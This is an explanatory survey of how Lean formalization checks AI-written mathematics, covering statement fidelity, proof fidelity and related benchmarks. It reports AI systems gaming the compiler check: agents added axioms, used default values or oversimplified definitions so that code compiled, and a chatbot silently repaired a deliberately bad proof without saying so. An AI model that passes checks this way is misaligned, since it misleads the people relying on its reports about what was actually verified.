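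Formal checking also confirmed the Kepler conjecture. After several years of work, the referees of the 1998 proof said they were 99% certain that it was correct. In 2009, Hales and several colleagues published corrections to it. The formal proof, about 500,000 lines of proof scripts by Hales' count, was completed in 2014. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's formal proof with the papers behind it. The agents found many differences in how the two state intermediate results, but none that established an error in the papers.

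These are famous theorems with many expert readers, so the record is weak evidence about a paper that three people have read. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues note in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before Anthropic formalized it.

OpenAI's 722 papers had no such history when they appeared. About 45% came with some Lean code. The Xena Project reported about a month later that a sign error had led to the retraction of three of the others. That is fewer than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without code, but it counts only errors found by then. A retraction means that a proof has failed and nobody has yet supplied another, so the theorem may still be true.

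### Errors that survived many readers

The best-known account of undetected errors is *Univalent Foundations* (2014) by Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal for work in algebraic geometry. In it he describes two of his own errors, which had very different consequences.

The first was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93. From 1993 on, several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their work without noticing anything wrong. In 1999–2000, Voevodsky lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medalist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma contained a mistake, and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for every application. The corrected version came out in 2006.

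The second error couldn't be fixed, because the theorem itself was false. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had announced it in 1989, and it related two kinds of mathematical object, ∞-groupoids and homotopy types. In 1998, Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that the theorem was false. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Simpson couldn't say where their proof went wrong, so other mathematicians couldn't tell which side had made the mistake. They stopped using the theorem, but nobody challenged Voevodsky and Kapranov, and Voevodsky went on believing it until the fall of 2013.

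The location of the error is still uncertain. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky, the main theorem is false and the error "probably lies in the proof of Lemma 3.4". Barnes and Christiano's debaters were in the same position when they knew an argument had to be flawed but couldn't find the flaw.

Voevodsky thought the first error had lasted because a technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" when it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check, and looks like other arguments known to be correct. Avigad counts reasoning by analogy among the habits that make proofs reliable, since a reader who knows one proof can concentrate on how the next one differs. Voevodsky's experience shows that errors can survive when readers notice the similarity but don't check the differences.

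Repairs can also be long and slow. Voevodsky recalls a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch in which the proof of the first lemma was wrong, which left almost all of the paper's claims unsupported. The new proof replaced one paragraph with 30 pages. It didn't become public until 1993, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it.

Neither of Voevodsky's errors was found through formalization. The first one frightened him, though, and around 2000 he started looking for a practical proof assistant. He couldn't find one then, but by 2014 he was using one for his own mathematics.

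### Can language models find the wrong step?

Researchers test this by giving models solutions whose errors experts have already marked. ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, has 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems. The model must identify the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that always reports an error gets zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 61.9 out of 100, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 87.9. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the small 2026 model trained without step labels came close to o1-mini's.

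Hard2Verify, which a team at Salesforce released in October 2025, is closer to checking real proofs. It uses recent, open-ended problems and solutions written by the strongest models of the time. Each step must be adequately justified as well as true, a standard that the "clearly" step in the argument about points on a circle failed to meet. People spent more than 500 hours labeling the steps. The team tested 29 models as checkers, and with a few exceptions, open models did worse than proprietary ones.

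Research problems in mathematics have no answer key, so experts have to grade the proofs themselves. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems such problems. Scientific American reports that in its second round, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from academic groups attempted ten problems, and at least one system got six or seven of them essentially right. But the systems also produced a lot of garbage, and separating the good proofs from the bad took "heroic interventions".

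Informal proofs by AI are harder to trust than equally polished ones by people, because much of what protects the human literature from errors depends on readers understanding the proofs. A reader who doesn't understand a proof can't test a lemma on a small example, think of another way to prove the result or see how to repair a gap. Avigad and colleagues call most of OpenAI's informal write-ups "impenetrable". They say much the same of its proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They see little doubt that this result is correct, because it came with a Lean proof.

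## Does the formal statement say what the words say?

A Lean proof lets mathematicians trust a result like OpenAI's without following the argument, but they still have to know what the result is. The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement. It has no access to the paper or textbook, so it cannot check whether the formal and informal statements mean the same thing. People have to establish this match, called statement fidelity, in some other way.

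### Which mistakes does a proof reveal?

The Xena Project illustrates the problem with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which amounts to this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, n > 2 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Lean accepts this definition. The statement resembles Fermat's theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The theorem is about positive numbers, so the formal version has to include that condition.

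Someone would discover this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement, because a working kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. A mistake that leaves the statement true, or makes it easier to prove, is more dangerous. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes one from a project on prime numbers. An inequality contained n^(3/2), but in the Lean version, written by GitHub's Copilot, 3/2 was a division of natural numbers. Lean rounds that down to 1, so n^(3/2) meant n. The code compiled and looked right, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof quickly proved the wrong inequality. Tao points out that a person might have noticed the proof was suspiciously easy.

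Tao also expected the mistake to surface when someone tried to use the inequality elsewhere in the project. The same is true of mistakes in intermediate lemmas in general. The kernel accepts the final theorem only if it follows from the lemmas as stated in Lean, so a mistranslated lemma can waste time but can't make the final theorem false. To know what has been proved, people need to check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

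### How much is there to read?

The definitions behind a formal statement can be long. Mathlib already had everything needed to state the Riemann hypothesis, but the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, uses concepts that Mathlib doesn't have yet. According to the Xena Project, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture submitted to Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A mistake in any definition in that code could change what the statement means.

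The same goes for the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, so their definitions are in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Tau Ceti's page on Reservoir describes an automated reviewer instructed to look for misformalized and vacuous statements. But the Xena Project considers the proof by Axiom's system to be by far the strongest evidence for the statement.

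A proof is evidence that the formal definitions are right. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and nobody could prove it. But a proof wouldn't reveal an extra entry, such as a group that isn't simple, because the statement would still be true. The Hodge submission is a statement without a proof, so it lacks even this evidence.

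### When the code states something else

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the paper's headline theorem, as with about 38 of OpenAI's 290 formalized results. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 question in commutative algebra. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which the Xena Project calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. The project has the impression that OpenAI published its papers before some of the formalizations were complete. Avigad and colleagues say that many of the formal and informal versions in the release differ in subtle or significant ways.

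A sharper dispute concerns a project at Meta. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe how AI agents translated 26 open-access textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. They report success for 2,855 of the 4,007 target statements, or 71.3%. Three AI judges scored each statement from 0 to 5, one for faithfulness, one for the integrity of the proof and one for the quality of the code. A statement needed at least 3 from each judge to pass.

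Mathematicians who opened the files were much less impressed. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes three of them from Lean's discussion forum. Jack McCarthy examined the book with a reported success rate of 56% (which matches the figure for *Geometry of Manifolds*) and "could not find a single one" of its statements without a fatal error. McCarthy put the true rate at 0%. Brian Nugent wrote that in the algebraic geometry book, the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced something useful.

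Meta had also asked professional mathematicians to review one book, on algebraic combinatorics, where 37 of 39 statements had passed. They found most of it solid, but not the hardest statements. Two results rested on axioms that the agents had added. One definition of an eigenvector allowed the zero vector, which satisfies the required equation for every number. In another place, the Lean version corrected the book by adding a missing condition. The book states that certain complex numbers of absolute value 1 must be roots of unity (numbers with some power equal to 1), but (3 + 4i)/5 is a counterexample.

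These accounts may all be accurate. Combinatorics deals mostly with finite sets, which are easy to define in Lean, while a book about manifolds needs elaborate definitions. Rammal and colleagues warn that agents sometimes replaced an object such as a manifold with an oversimplified one, and that the error carried over into many of the statements that used it. A few bad definitions could explain how 40 statements passed the judges without satisfying an expert. We can't infer the true rate for all 26 books from forum posts about two, but the posts are a good reason not to take 71.3% at face value. In slides from June 2026, Meta (2026) listed working with Lean experts on faithfulness checking as a next step.

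### The default-value trap

A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. Textbooks leave 1/0 undefined, but Mathlib sets it to 0. Mathlib also sets the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to the zero matrix, and the least element of an empty set of natural numbers to 0. These default values let an author write a fraction without first proving that the denominator isn't zero. They cause no contradiction, because theorems that need the condition, such as the cancellation theorem, still require a proof of it. But they can change the meaning of a sentence translated into Lean.

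In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, a textbook author picks a polynomial from a list. The author defines n as the least natural number for which a certain equation built from this polynomial has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. Then n is supposed to be the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. There is no such number, since n = n + 0 for every n, and so the author's remark is about something that doesn't exist. Yet Lean accepts the following translation, which is a simplified version of theirs:

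```lean
def NoSolution (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n
noncomputable def leastN : ℕ := sInf {n | NoSolution n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (leastN + 1)

example : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The function sInf returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The set here is empty, so leastN is 0 and r is 1. The last line is then true, because 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, and Lean gives no warning that the number in the textbook doesn't exist.

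A careful translator would also require a proof that the set isn't empty. Nobody could supply one for this equation, so the requirement would expose the problem in the text.

Default values can also turn a true statement into a false one. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate the claim that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The informal claim is implicitly about invertible matrices. In the Lean version, the zero matrix counts as its own inverse, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

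### Can a program always avoid the trap?

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell whether a number like the textbook's n exists. Their Theorem A.3 concerns polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ, where k is at least 9. Let p₀, p₁, p₂, … be a list of all such polynomials, in an order that a program can produce. Let D be the set of positions e for which there is a natural number n such that pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The theorem is that D is Σ⁰₂-complete.

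Σ⁰₂ is the class of questions of the form "is there an n such that, for all x, …?", where a program can check whatever comes after "for all x". The question whether e is in D has this form. "Complete" means that a program can translate every question in the class into a question about D.

The proof starts from the question of whether a given program has an input on which it runs forever. Logicians already know this question to be complete.

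1. A theorem of Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich, in a refined version, supplies a single polynomial q(e, n, x₁, …, x₉). The equation q = 0 has a solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x₉ exactly when program number e stops on input n.
2. For a fixed program e, q is a polynomial in n and the x's. It therefore appears somewhere on the list, and a search will find its position, t(e).
3. The position t(e) is in D exactly when there is an n for which the equation has no solution, which means that program e runs forever on input n.

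Anyone who could decide membership in D could therefore decide whether a program stops on every input. This is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program stops on one given input. An oracle for the halting problem would settle only one input at a time, and there are infinitely many inputs. Bastounis and colleagues get harder and harder versions of the question by adding more alternations of "there is" and "for all". They conclude, informally, that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem".

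The theorem is correct, but this conclusion overstates its relevance to everyday translation. The theorem rules out a program that is right about every polynomial on the list, and it implies nothing about how often a program would be wrong about the sentences in ordinary papers. The halting problem is undecidable too, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop. An author who writes "the least n such that" also usually has a reason to think such an n exists, and a translator can ask for that reason.

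The translator doesn't have to know whether the number n exists. It can make the existence of n part of the formal statement and leave the proof for later. People have stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, though no one knows whether it is true. The undecidability arises because Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to refuse to translate whenever n doesn't exist, so it has to settle whether n exists first.

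Their practical warning is more persuasive. They describe a system that revises a translation only until it compiles in Lean, and a default value is an easy way to make it compile.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university textbooks. Without any tools, it produced 54 translations that compiled, and AI judges accepted 45 of these as faithful. When it could see Lean's error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but the number that compiled without being accepted rose from 9 to 76. In runs with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

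### Ways to test a translation

If a trusted formal version of a statement already exists, Lean can help compare a new translation with it by checking a proof that each version implies the other. A wrong translation can pass this test, because any two true statements imply each other. For example, Bastounis and colleagues imagine a translator that confuses "there are infinitely many odd numbers" with "there are infinitely many primes". Both are theorems, so Lean could prove that they are equivalent.

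A method called BEq narrows the loophole by checking that each proof uses the statement it is supposed to start from. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 183 pairs of translations, each with one that an expert had confirmed and one that the judges had accepted. BEq found proofs in both directions for 113 pairs. For the other 70, the search ended without an answer, so the two versions may still be equivalent.

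Most statements have no trusted formal version. For these, one language model can translate the Lean code back into English without seeing the original statement, and a second can compare the translation with the original. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, did this while formalizing the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work. The method can reveal a missing condition, but a subtle mistake may still look right in the translation.

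One entry in the library lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral in the upper right quarter of the complex plane in order of absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of all the same zeros in order of their real parts. No such list exists, because some of the zeros have real parts as close to 0 as we like, so whichever zero comes first, the list leaves out another with a smaller real part. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, which made any conclusion provable, and Lean accepted a proof. The back-translation looked faithful, and every model judge in the comparison passed the statement.

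Mei and Douglas caught this mistake with a mechanical test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory.

Another of their tests, which evaluates a formula at sample points, caught a mistake that no model judge detected. The English statement was false and the Lean version translated it correctly, so checking fidelity alone would not have revealed the mistake. The statement claimed a bound on the Taylor series of a class of functions. For eᶻ, one case of the bound says that |z| ≤ C|z|² for some constant C, which fails when z is nonzero and close enough to 0.

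Mei and Douglas then compared their combined checks with single AI judges on three collections of translations. The table gives the share of accepted translations that were wrong:

| Method | Special functions | University textbook statements | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 15.7% | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 31.0% | 9.2% | 21.4% |

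The combined checks missed the fewest mistakes, but they also flagged 45.1%, 38.4% and 14.7% of the correct translations in the three collections. The percentages in the table also depend on how many translations were wrong before checking. More than half of the special-function statements were wrong, some because Mei and Douglas had altered them on purpose. They also used 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a 2023 benchmark of undergraduate problems, and an earlier audit had labeled 204 of those incorrect.

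Researchers still judge all other methods against human review, but human reviewers also disagree. Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers score 59 translations independently, and each pair of reviewers gave the same verdict in 76% to 91% of cases. An automatic rule that required high marks from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept a translation agreed with the human majority on 54 of the 59. The majority confirmed 44 of the rule's 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections.

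### How good are current systems?

AI systems have quickly become much better at this. On the 227 textbook statements, the rule accepted only 10% to 14% of the translations by specialized systems such as StepFun-Formalizer. It accepted about 20% from GPT-5.2 working alone and 57.7% from GPT-5.2 with error messages, a search tool and a drafting tool. Zhang and colleagues then tried two newer models without any tools. GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled 94.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5's compiled 96.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted each model's translations of 83.3% of the statements.

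The newer models probably did better than these figures suggest. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations that compiled, but two newer AI models reviewed these more carefully and found a translation error in only 4. They attributed the other 50 rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, false or ambiguous textbook statements, or both. When Zhang and colleagues tested this review against human verdicts, it missed about one error in six, so the true number may be slightly higher than 4. One of the reviewing models, Claude Opus 5.5, was also checking its own translations.

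As translators improve, a judge's own mistakes make up more of its rejections, so measuring a very good translator requires an even better judge. Suppose a judge is wrong 10% of the time, on good and bad translations alike, and checks 1,000 translations. If 300 are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are justified. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so only 8% are justified.

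The newer models' overall error rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The models may also have seen the textbooks, which are public, in training. They were asked for a single theorem each time and told not to invent definitions, so the test provides little evidence about statements like the classification of finite simple groups, or about the manifolds in Meta's textbooks, where most of the difficulty is in the definitions.

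In large projects, more statements have already been proved than have passed fidelity checks. The library that Mei and Douglas are formalizing has 8,833 numbered equations. So far, 1,326 have a formal statement and 1,142 have a complete proof, but only 641 have passed the fidelity checks. Lean has therefore accepted proofs for at least 501 equations that have not passed those checks. Many of their formal statements are probably faithful anyway, since the checks are strict.

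Avigad and colleagues want to build a comprehensive, high-quality library before trying to formalize all of mathematics quickly, mainly so that mathematicians can use and understand the results. Such a library would also make it easier to check that a formal statement matches the informal one, because experts could examine each definition once and later authors could state their theorems in a few lines.

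## If the formal proof passes, were the informal steps right?

Suppose experts have confirmed that a formal statement means the same as the written theorem, and Lean has accepted a formal proof that an AI system based on the written proof. The theorem is then true, but the written proof may still be wrong. Lean's acceptance shows that the written proof is right only if the formal proof follows the same argument, a property called proof fidelity. Lean can't check this, just as it can't check whether the formal statement matches the written theorem (statement fidelity).

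### A wrong proof that passes

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a cubic polynomial, p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 for every real number x ≥ −1. This is true, but they deliberately gave it a bad proof, which goes roughly like this:

> The polynomial has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². Neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1, so p(x) ≥ 0.

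Both sentences are false. At x = 0, p(x) is 1, but (x − 1)(x + 1)² is −1 and its first factor is negative. The double root is at 1, so the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

They gave this proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument in Lean with code that compiles. It found the correct roots and returned a correct proof. A short proof of this kind looks like this:

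```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have had (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 in the second line, and Lean would have rejected it. The chatbot instead wrote code that compiled but didn't follow the argument. A user who checked only whether the code compiled would think Lean had verified the bad proof.

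In their second example, the written proof is correct. The trace of a square matrix is the sum of the entries on its diagonal, and the theorem is that the trace of A² is never negative if A is real and symmetric. The written proof switches to a basis in which A is diagonal, with its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ on the diagonal. This doesn't change the trace, so the trace of A² is λ₁² + … + λₙ², a sum of squares.

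The chatbot's Lean proof doesn't change the basis. It writes the trace of A² as the sum of aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ over all i and j. Since A is symmetric, each term equals aᵢⱼ², so this is also a sum of squares. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so the written proof's sum is 9 + 1 = 10 and the Lean proof's sum is 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

Both arguments are correct, but Lean checked nothing about eigenvalues or bases. If the author had made a mistake in that part of the written proof, the same Lean proof would still have passed.

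### Why translation repairs mistakes

Bastounis and colleagues trace these changes to the way AI systems usually formalize proofs. The system drafts a formal proof, using the written one as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts it. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), from the University of Washington's programming-languages group, UW PLSE, describes an agent that worked this way. It preferred to write out a whole proof first, then read the error messages and fix the tactics that had failed.

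Nothing in this loop compares the formal proof with the written one. If the written proof contains a false step, a faithful translation can't pass, because a working kernel won't accept a proof of that step. The loop can end only once the system has repaired or avoided the step.

Some systems do stop the AI from changing the theorem. *LeanFlow* (2026), a workflow from the Swiss university EPFL, freezes the formal statements. The AI can add helper lemmas but can't weaken the theorem it has to prove. Its prover loop accepts an edit to the proof once Lean has passed it, so the argument can still change.

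That freedom is useful to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that the code in such a project serves only to compile the theorem, so its quality matters much less.

As a test of the written proof, though, the loop amounts to outcome supervision, with the theorem as the final answer. The bad proof about the cubic passes because its conclusion is right, which is also why the solution with "2 days in a day" got full marks. The test becomes less informative as AI provers improve, because a system that can prove the cubic inequality unaided will succeed whether it starts from a correct proof, a wrong one or none at all.

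Back-translation doesn't avoid the problem. As Bastounis and colleagues point out, someone would still have to check the English version and compare its reasoning with the original argument.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

This matters more when people can't easily check the written proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. After an internal system found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. Like Avigad and colleagues, mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found the 166-page paper hard to read.

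Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the paper with the closest theorems in the Lean code, and neither pair matched.

The first is in Lemma 8.6, which is about undoing a derivative taken in a fixed direction on a torus (a square with its opposite edges glued together). If N is that derivative and F is a function whose average is zero, the lemma bounds N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m. The paper's bound uses the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the Lean version needs them up to order m + 5.

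The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. To undo the derivative, we split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and divide each wave by a number that can be nearly as small as 1/|k|. This can make the wave about |k| times larger, which one extra derivative of F compensates for. The waves must also shrink fast enough for the sum of their sizes to be finite. For this, the paper uses three more derivatives, which make the waves shrink like 1/|k|³, and the Lean proof uses four, which give 1/|k|⁴.

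In two dimensions, 1/|k|³ decays fast enough, so the paper's bound looks right. But Lean hasn't checked it, and the weaker Lean theorem doesn't imply it. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound elsewhere has to rely on the written argument. The extra derivative doesn't affect the main theorem, because the functions involved are smooth and OpenAI's paper controls their derivatives of every order.

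The second mismatch is in a proof that a certain flow is unique. The proof takes two supposed solutions and shows that the difference between their velocities, w, is zero. Along the way, it bounds an integral that involves w and the difference in pressure, over a region whose size is set by R. Let B measure the size of w in this region, and let A measure the size of its gradient. Apart from constant factors, the two bounds are:

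- Paper: (B + 1)√B / R + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4)
- Lean: (√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4)

The last terms are the same, but the Lean bound also depends on A, and there is no simple way to get the paper's bound from it. The paper cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses an inequality that introduces the gradient, and then needs only an easier fact about the same operators. The AI may have taken this route because a formal proof can't simply cite a book. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment in the time interval rather than almost every moment.

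These comparisons took careful manual work, but AI may reduce the effort. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes, although their prompts specified where to look.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem, and neither mismatch is evidence of an error in the paper. Hales lists the theorem among results that people have formalized, alongside the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem. Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

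They call the differences mistranslations, which seems a little harsh. OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalizing the "results presented in" the paper, which doesn't clearly imply that it follows every proof. The Lean code also has recognizable counterparts to both estimates, so it seems to follow at least some of the paper's plan. That gives some support to the plan, but much less to the details.

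The details of the written proof matter to anyone who wants to learn from it. Bastounis and colleagues note that mathematicians care about famous problems largely because the methods used to solve them may be useful elsewhere. If people accepted a wrong written proof because the Lean proof was correct, the written proof could mislead readers and future AI systems trained on the mathematical literature.

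### Formalizing as a test of an argument

Mathematicians use formalization to test written proofs, and it can work well. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, suggests that authors unsure of a proof formalize it and see whether the argument breaks. Lee's example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to check a proof. A team led by Johan Commelin completed it in July 2022.

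People wrote the formal proof in that project. When a written step doesn't work, a person formalizing it has to notice the problem before fixing it. An automatic loop can make the same repair without reporting it, so the author gets a verified theorem and never learns about the mistake.

According to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, a typical paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations has five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. Taylor and collaborators use automatic formalization in Lean to establish "checkpoints" along the way, which lets them take bigger risks in the rest of the work.

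A checkpoint is a statement that the author can read and compare with the draft. If the statement is false and has been translated faithfully, Lean won't accept any proof of it. The argument leading up to it can still change, but a mistake can't spread from one part of the paper to the next. Taylor found that about 10 hours of classes were enough preparation for checking that papers had been formalized correctly. More than a dozen people in the same research community have now verified papers in Lean. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but Taylor's account describes one group's experience and doesn't measure how many errors the method catches.

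Formalizing a proof has become easy. Armstrong (2026) reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that formalizing a 145-page paper written with Vicol took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines of code. Hardly anyone would read that much code to find where it departs from the paper, so the system needs to report the departures.

*PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system designed to do this. The system stops and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading. It describes each repair in ordinary mathematical language, and the author can accept it, decline it or suggest something else. At the end, the author gets a revised paper, a report of the changes, and Lean code that links each declaration to the statement it formalizes. If the system worked as intended on the bad proof about the cubic, it would propose a new factorization instead of silently using one.

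### Tying formal steps to written ones

A stricter approach requires a formal counterpart for each written step. StepProof (Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a proof one step at a time in the proof assistant Isabelle. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in this method. Each step can use everything before it, so the prover can ignore the earlier step that the author relied on.

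They found an example in a proof that the square of an odd number n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. The written proof sets n = 2k + 1, expands n² to 4k² + 4k + 1, and factors this as 4k(k + 1) + 1. When they let the prover use any earlier step, it derived the factored form directly from n = 2k + 1. It had also proved the expansion, but never used it.

Their own system, ProofFlow, prevents this in three stages:

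1. A language model breaks the written proof into steps and draws a graph showing which earlier steps each one depends on.
2. A model translates each step into a separate Lean lemma, which can assume only the steps it depends on in the graph.
3. A model tries to prove each lemma in Lean.

If the last stage fails on a lemma that seems to be a faithful translation, the system tries to prove the lemma's negation. If it succeeds, it flags the written step as faulty.

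In this system, the first lemma for the bad proof about the cubic would be that x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every real x. This lemma can't be proved because it is false at x = 0. The check would therefore correctly reject the written proof at its first step, even though the theorem is true.

Cabral and colleagues tested the methods on 184 undergraduate-level theorems with written proofs. They gave each ProofFlow step a score from 0 to 1. A step scored 0 if its code didn't compile or if it used the wrong earlier steps. Otherwise, the score depended on how closely a language model judged the lemma to match the text. These are the results with reasoning models and up to five attempts at each stage:

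| Method | Average score | Whole proofs that compiled | Output tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofFlow | 0.545 | 37.5% | 94,200 |
| ProofFlow without the graph restriction | 0.417 | 35.3% | 98,500 |
| Whole proof at once | 0.279 | 57.1% | 15,100 |
| StepProof's method | 0.029 | 11.9% | 32,900 |

ProofFlow scored almost twice as high as translating the whole proof at once, but it completed far fewer proofs and generated about six times as much output. Some drop in completed proofs is to be expected, because a system that has to follow the author's argument can't switch to an easier one.

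The scores exaggerate ProofFlow's advantage. ProofFlow keeps the credit for its other steps when one fails, whereas a proof translated all at once scores 0 if a single error stops it compiling. The result for StepProof's method is also a poor guide to the original system, because Cabral and colleagues ran the method in Lean, where the models had trouble keeping the indentation consistent and one failed step ruined all the later ones. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do much better with every method.

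ProofFlow's failures are its most informative result. Of its 1,737 steps, 53.3% went through without an error. Another 38.9% failed in translation, mostly because the Lean lemma didn't match the meaning of the text. The system could neither prove nor disprove the lemma in 5.6% of steps, and it proved the negation in 2.2%. Some of the steps in that 2.2% contained real mistakes or unstated assumptions, but a bad translation can also turn a correct step into a false lemma.

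Checking a written proof is much more demanding than checking a theorem, because people need to confirm that every step was translated faithfully, not just the final statement and its definitions.

Even when each step is translated faithfully, the formal proof can justify a step differently from the written proof, because Lean accepts any valid proof of a lemma. A written proof that says only "this is obvious" has one step, and it passes if the AI can prove the theorem. A useful check therefore also has to detect steps that are too big.

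*Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, by Mehta, Lu and colleagues, describes LeanTutor, a system that gives students feedback on their proofs. Suppose a student must show that the largest absolute value in a list of numbers, M, is no bigger than the sum of all the absolute values, S. A good answer might note that M is the absolute value of some number xⱼ in the list, and that |xⱼ| ≤ S. LeanTutor turns each claim into a lemma, proves it and assembles the full proof. A student who writes only "clearly M ≤ S" has made a true claim that Lean can prove, but a teacher may want to see the reason.

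LeanTutor flags a claim as a jump if its Lean proof covers two or more items on the teacher's grading rubric. On 50 answers to one problem, withholding credit for such jumps raised agreement with human graders from 57.1% to 62.1%. The improvement is small and may not carry over to other problems.

Mehta and colleagues also measured how much of the students' reasoning was preserved in the Lean translations, using 100 homework proofs from a linear algebra course at Berkeley. A language model judged which written steps and Lean lemmas made the same claim. About 79% of the lemmas matched something a student had written, but only 72% of the students' steps had a matching lemma. If Lean accepts a proof, that is little evidence that the unmatched steps were right.

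## Can formal checks supervise the reasoning steps of a model?

When a model writes its proofs directly in Lean, Lean checks the model's own steps without translation. If Lean's kernel accepts the finished proof, every step in it is valid. Most models reason in prose, however, and a formal checker can check a prose step only after it has been translated into a formal language.

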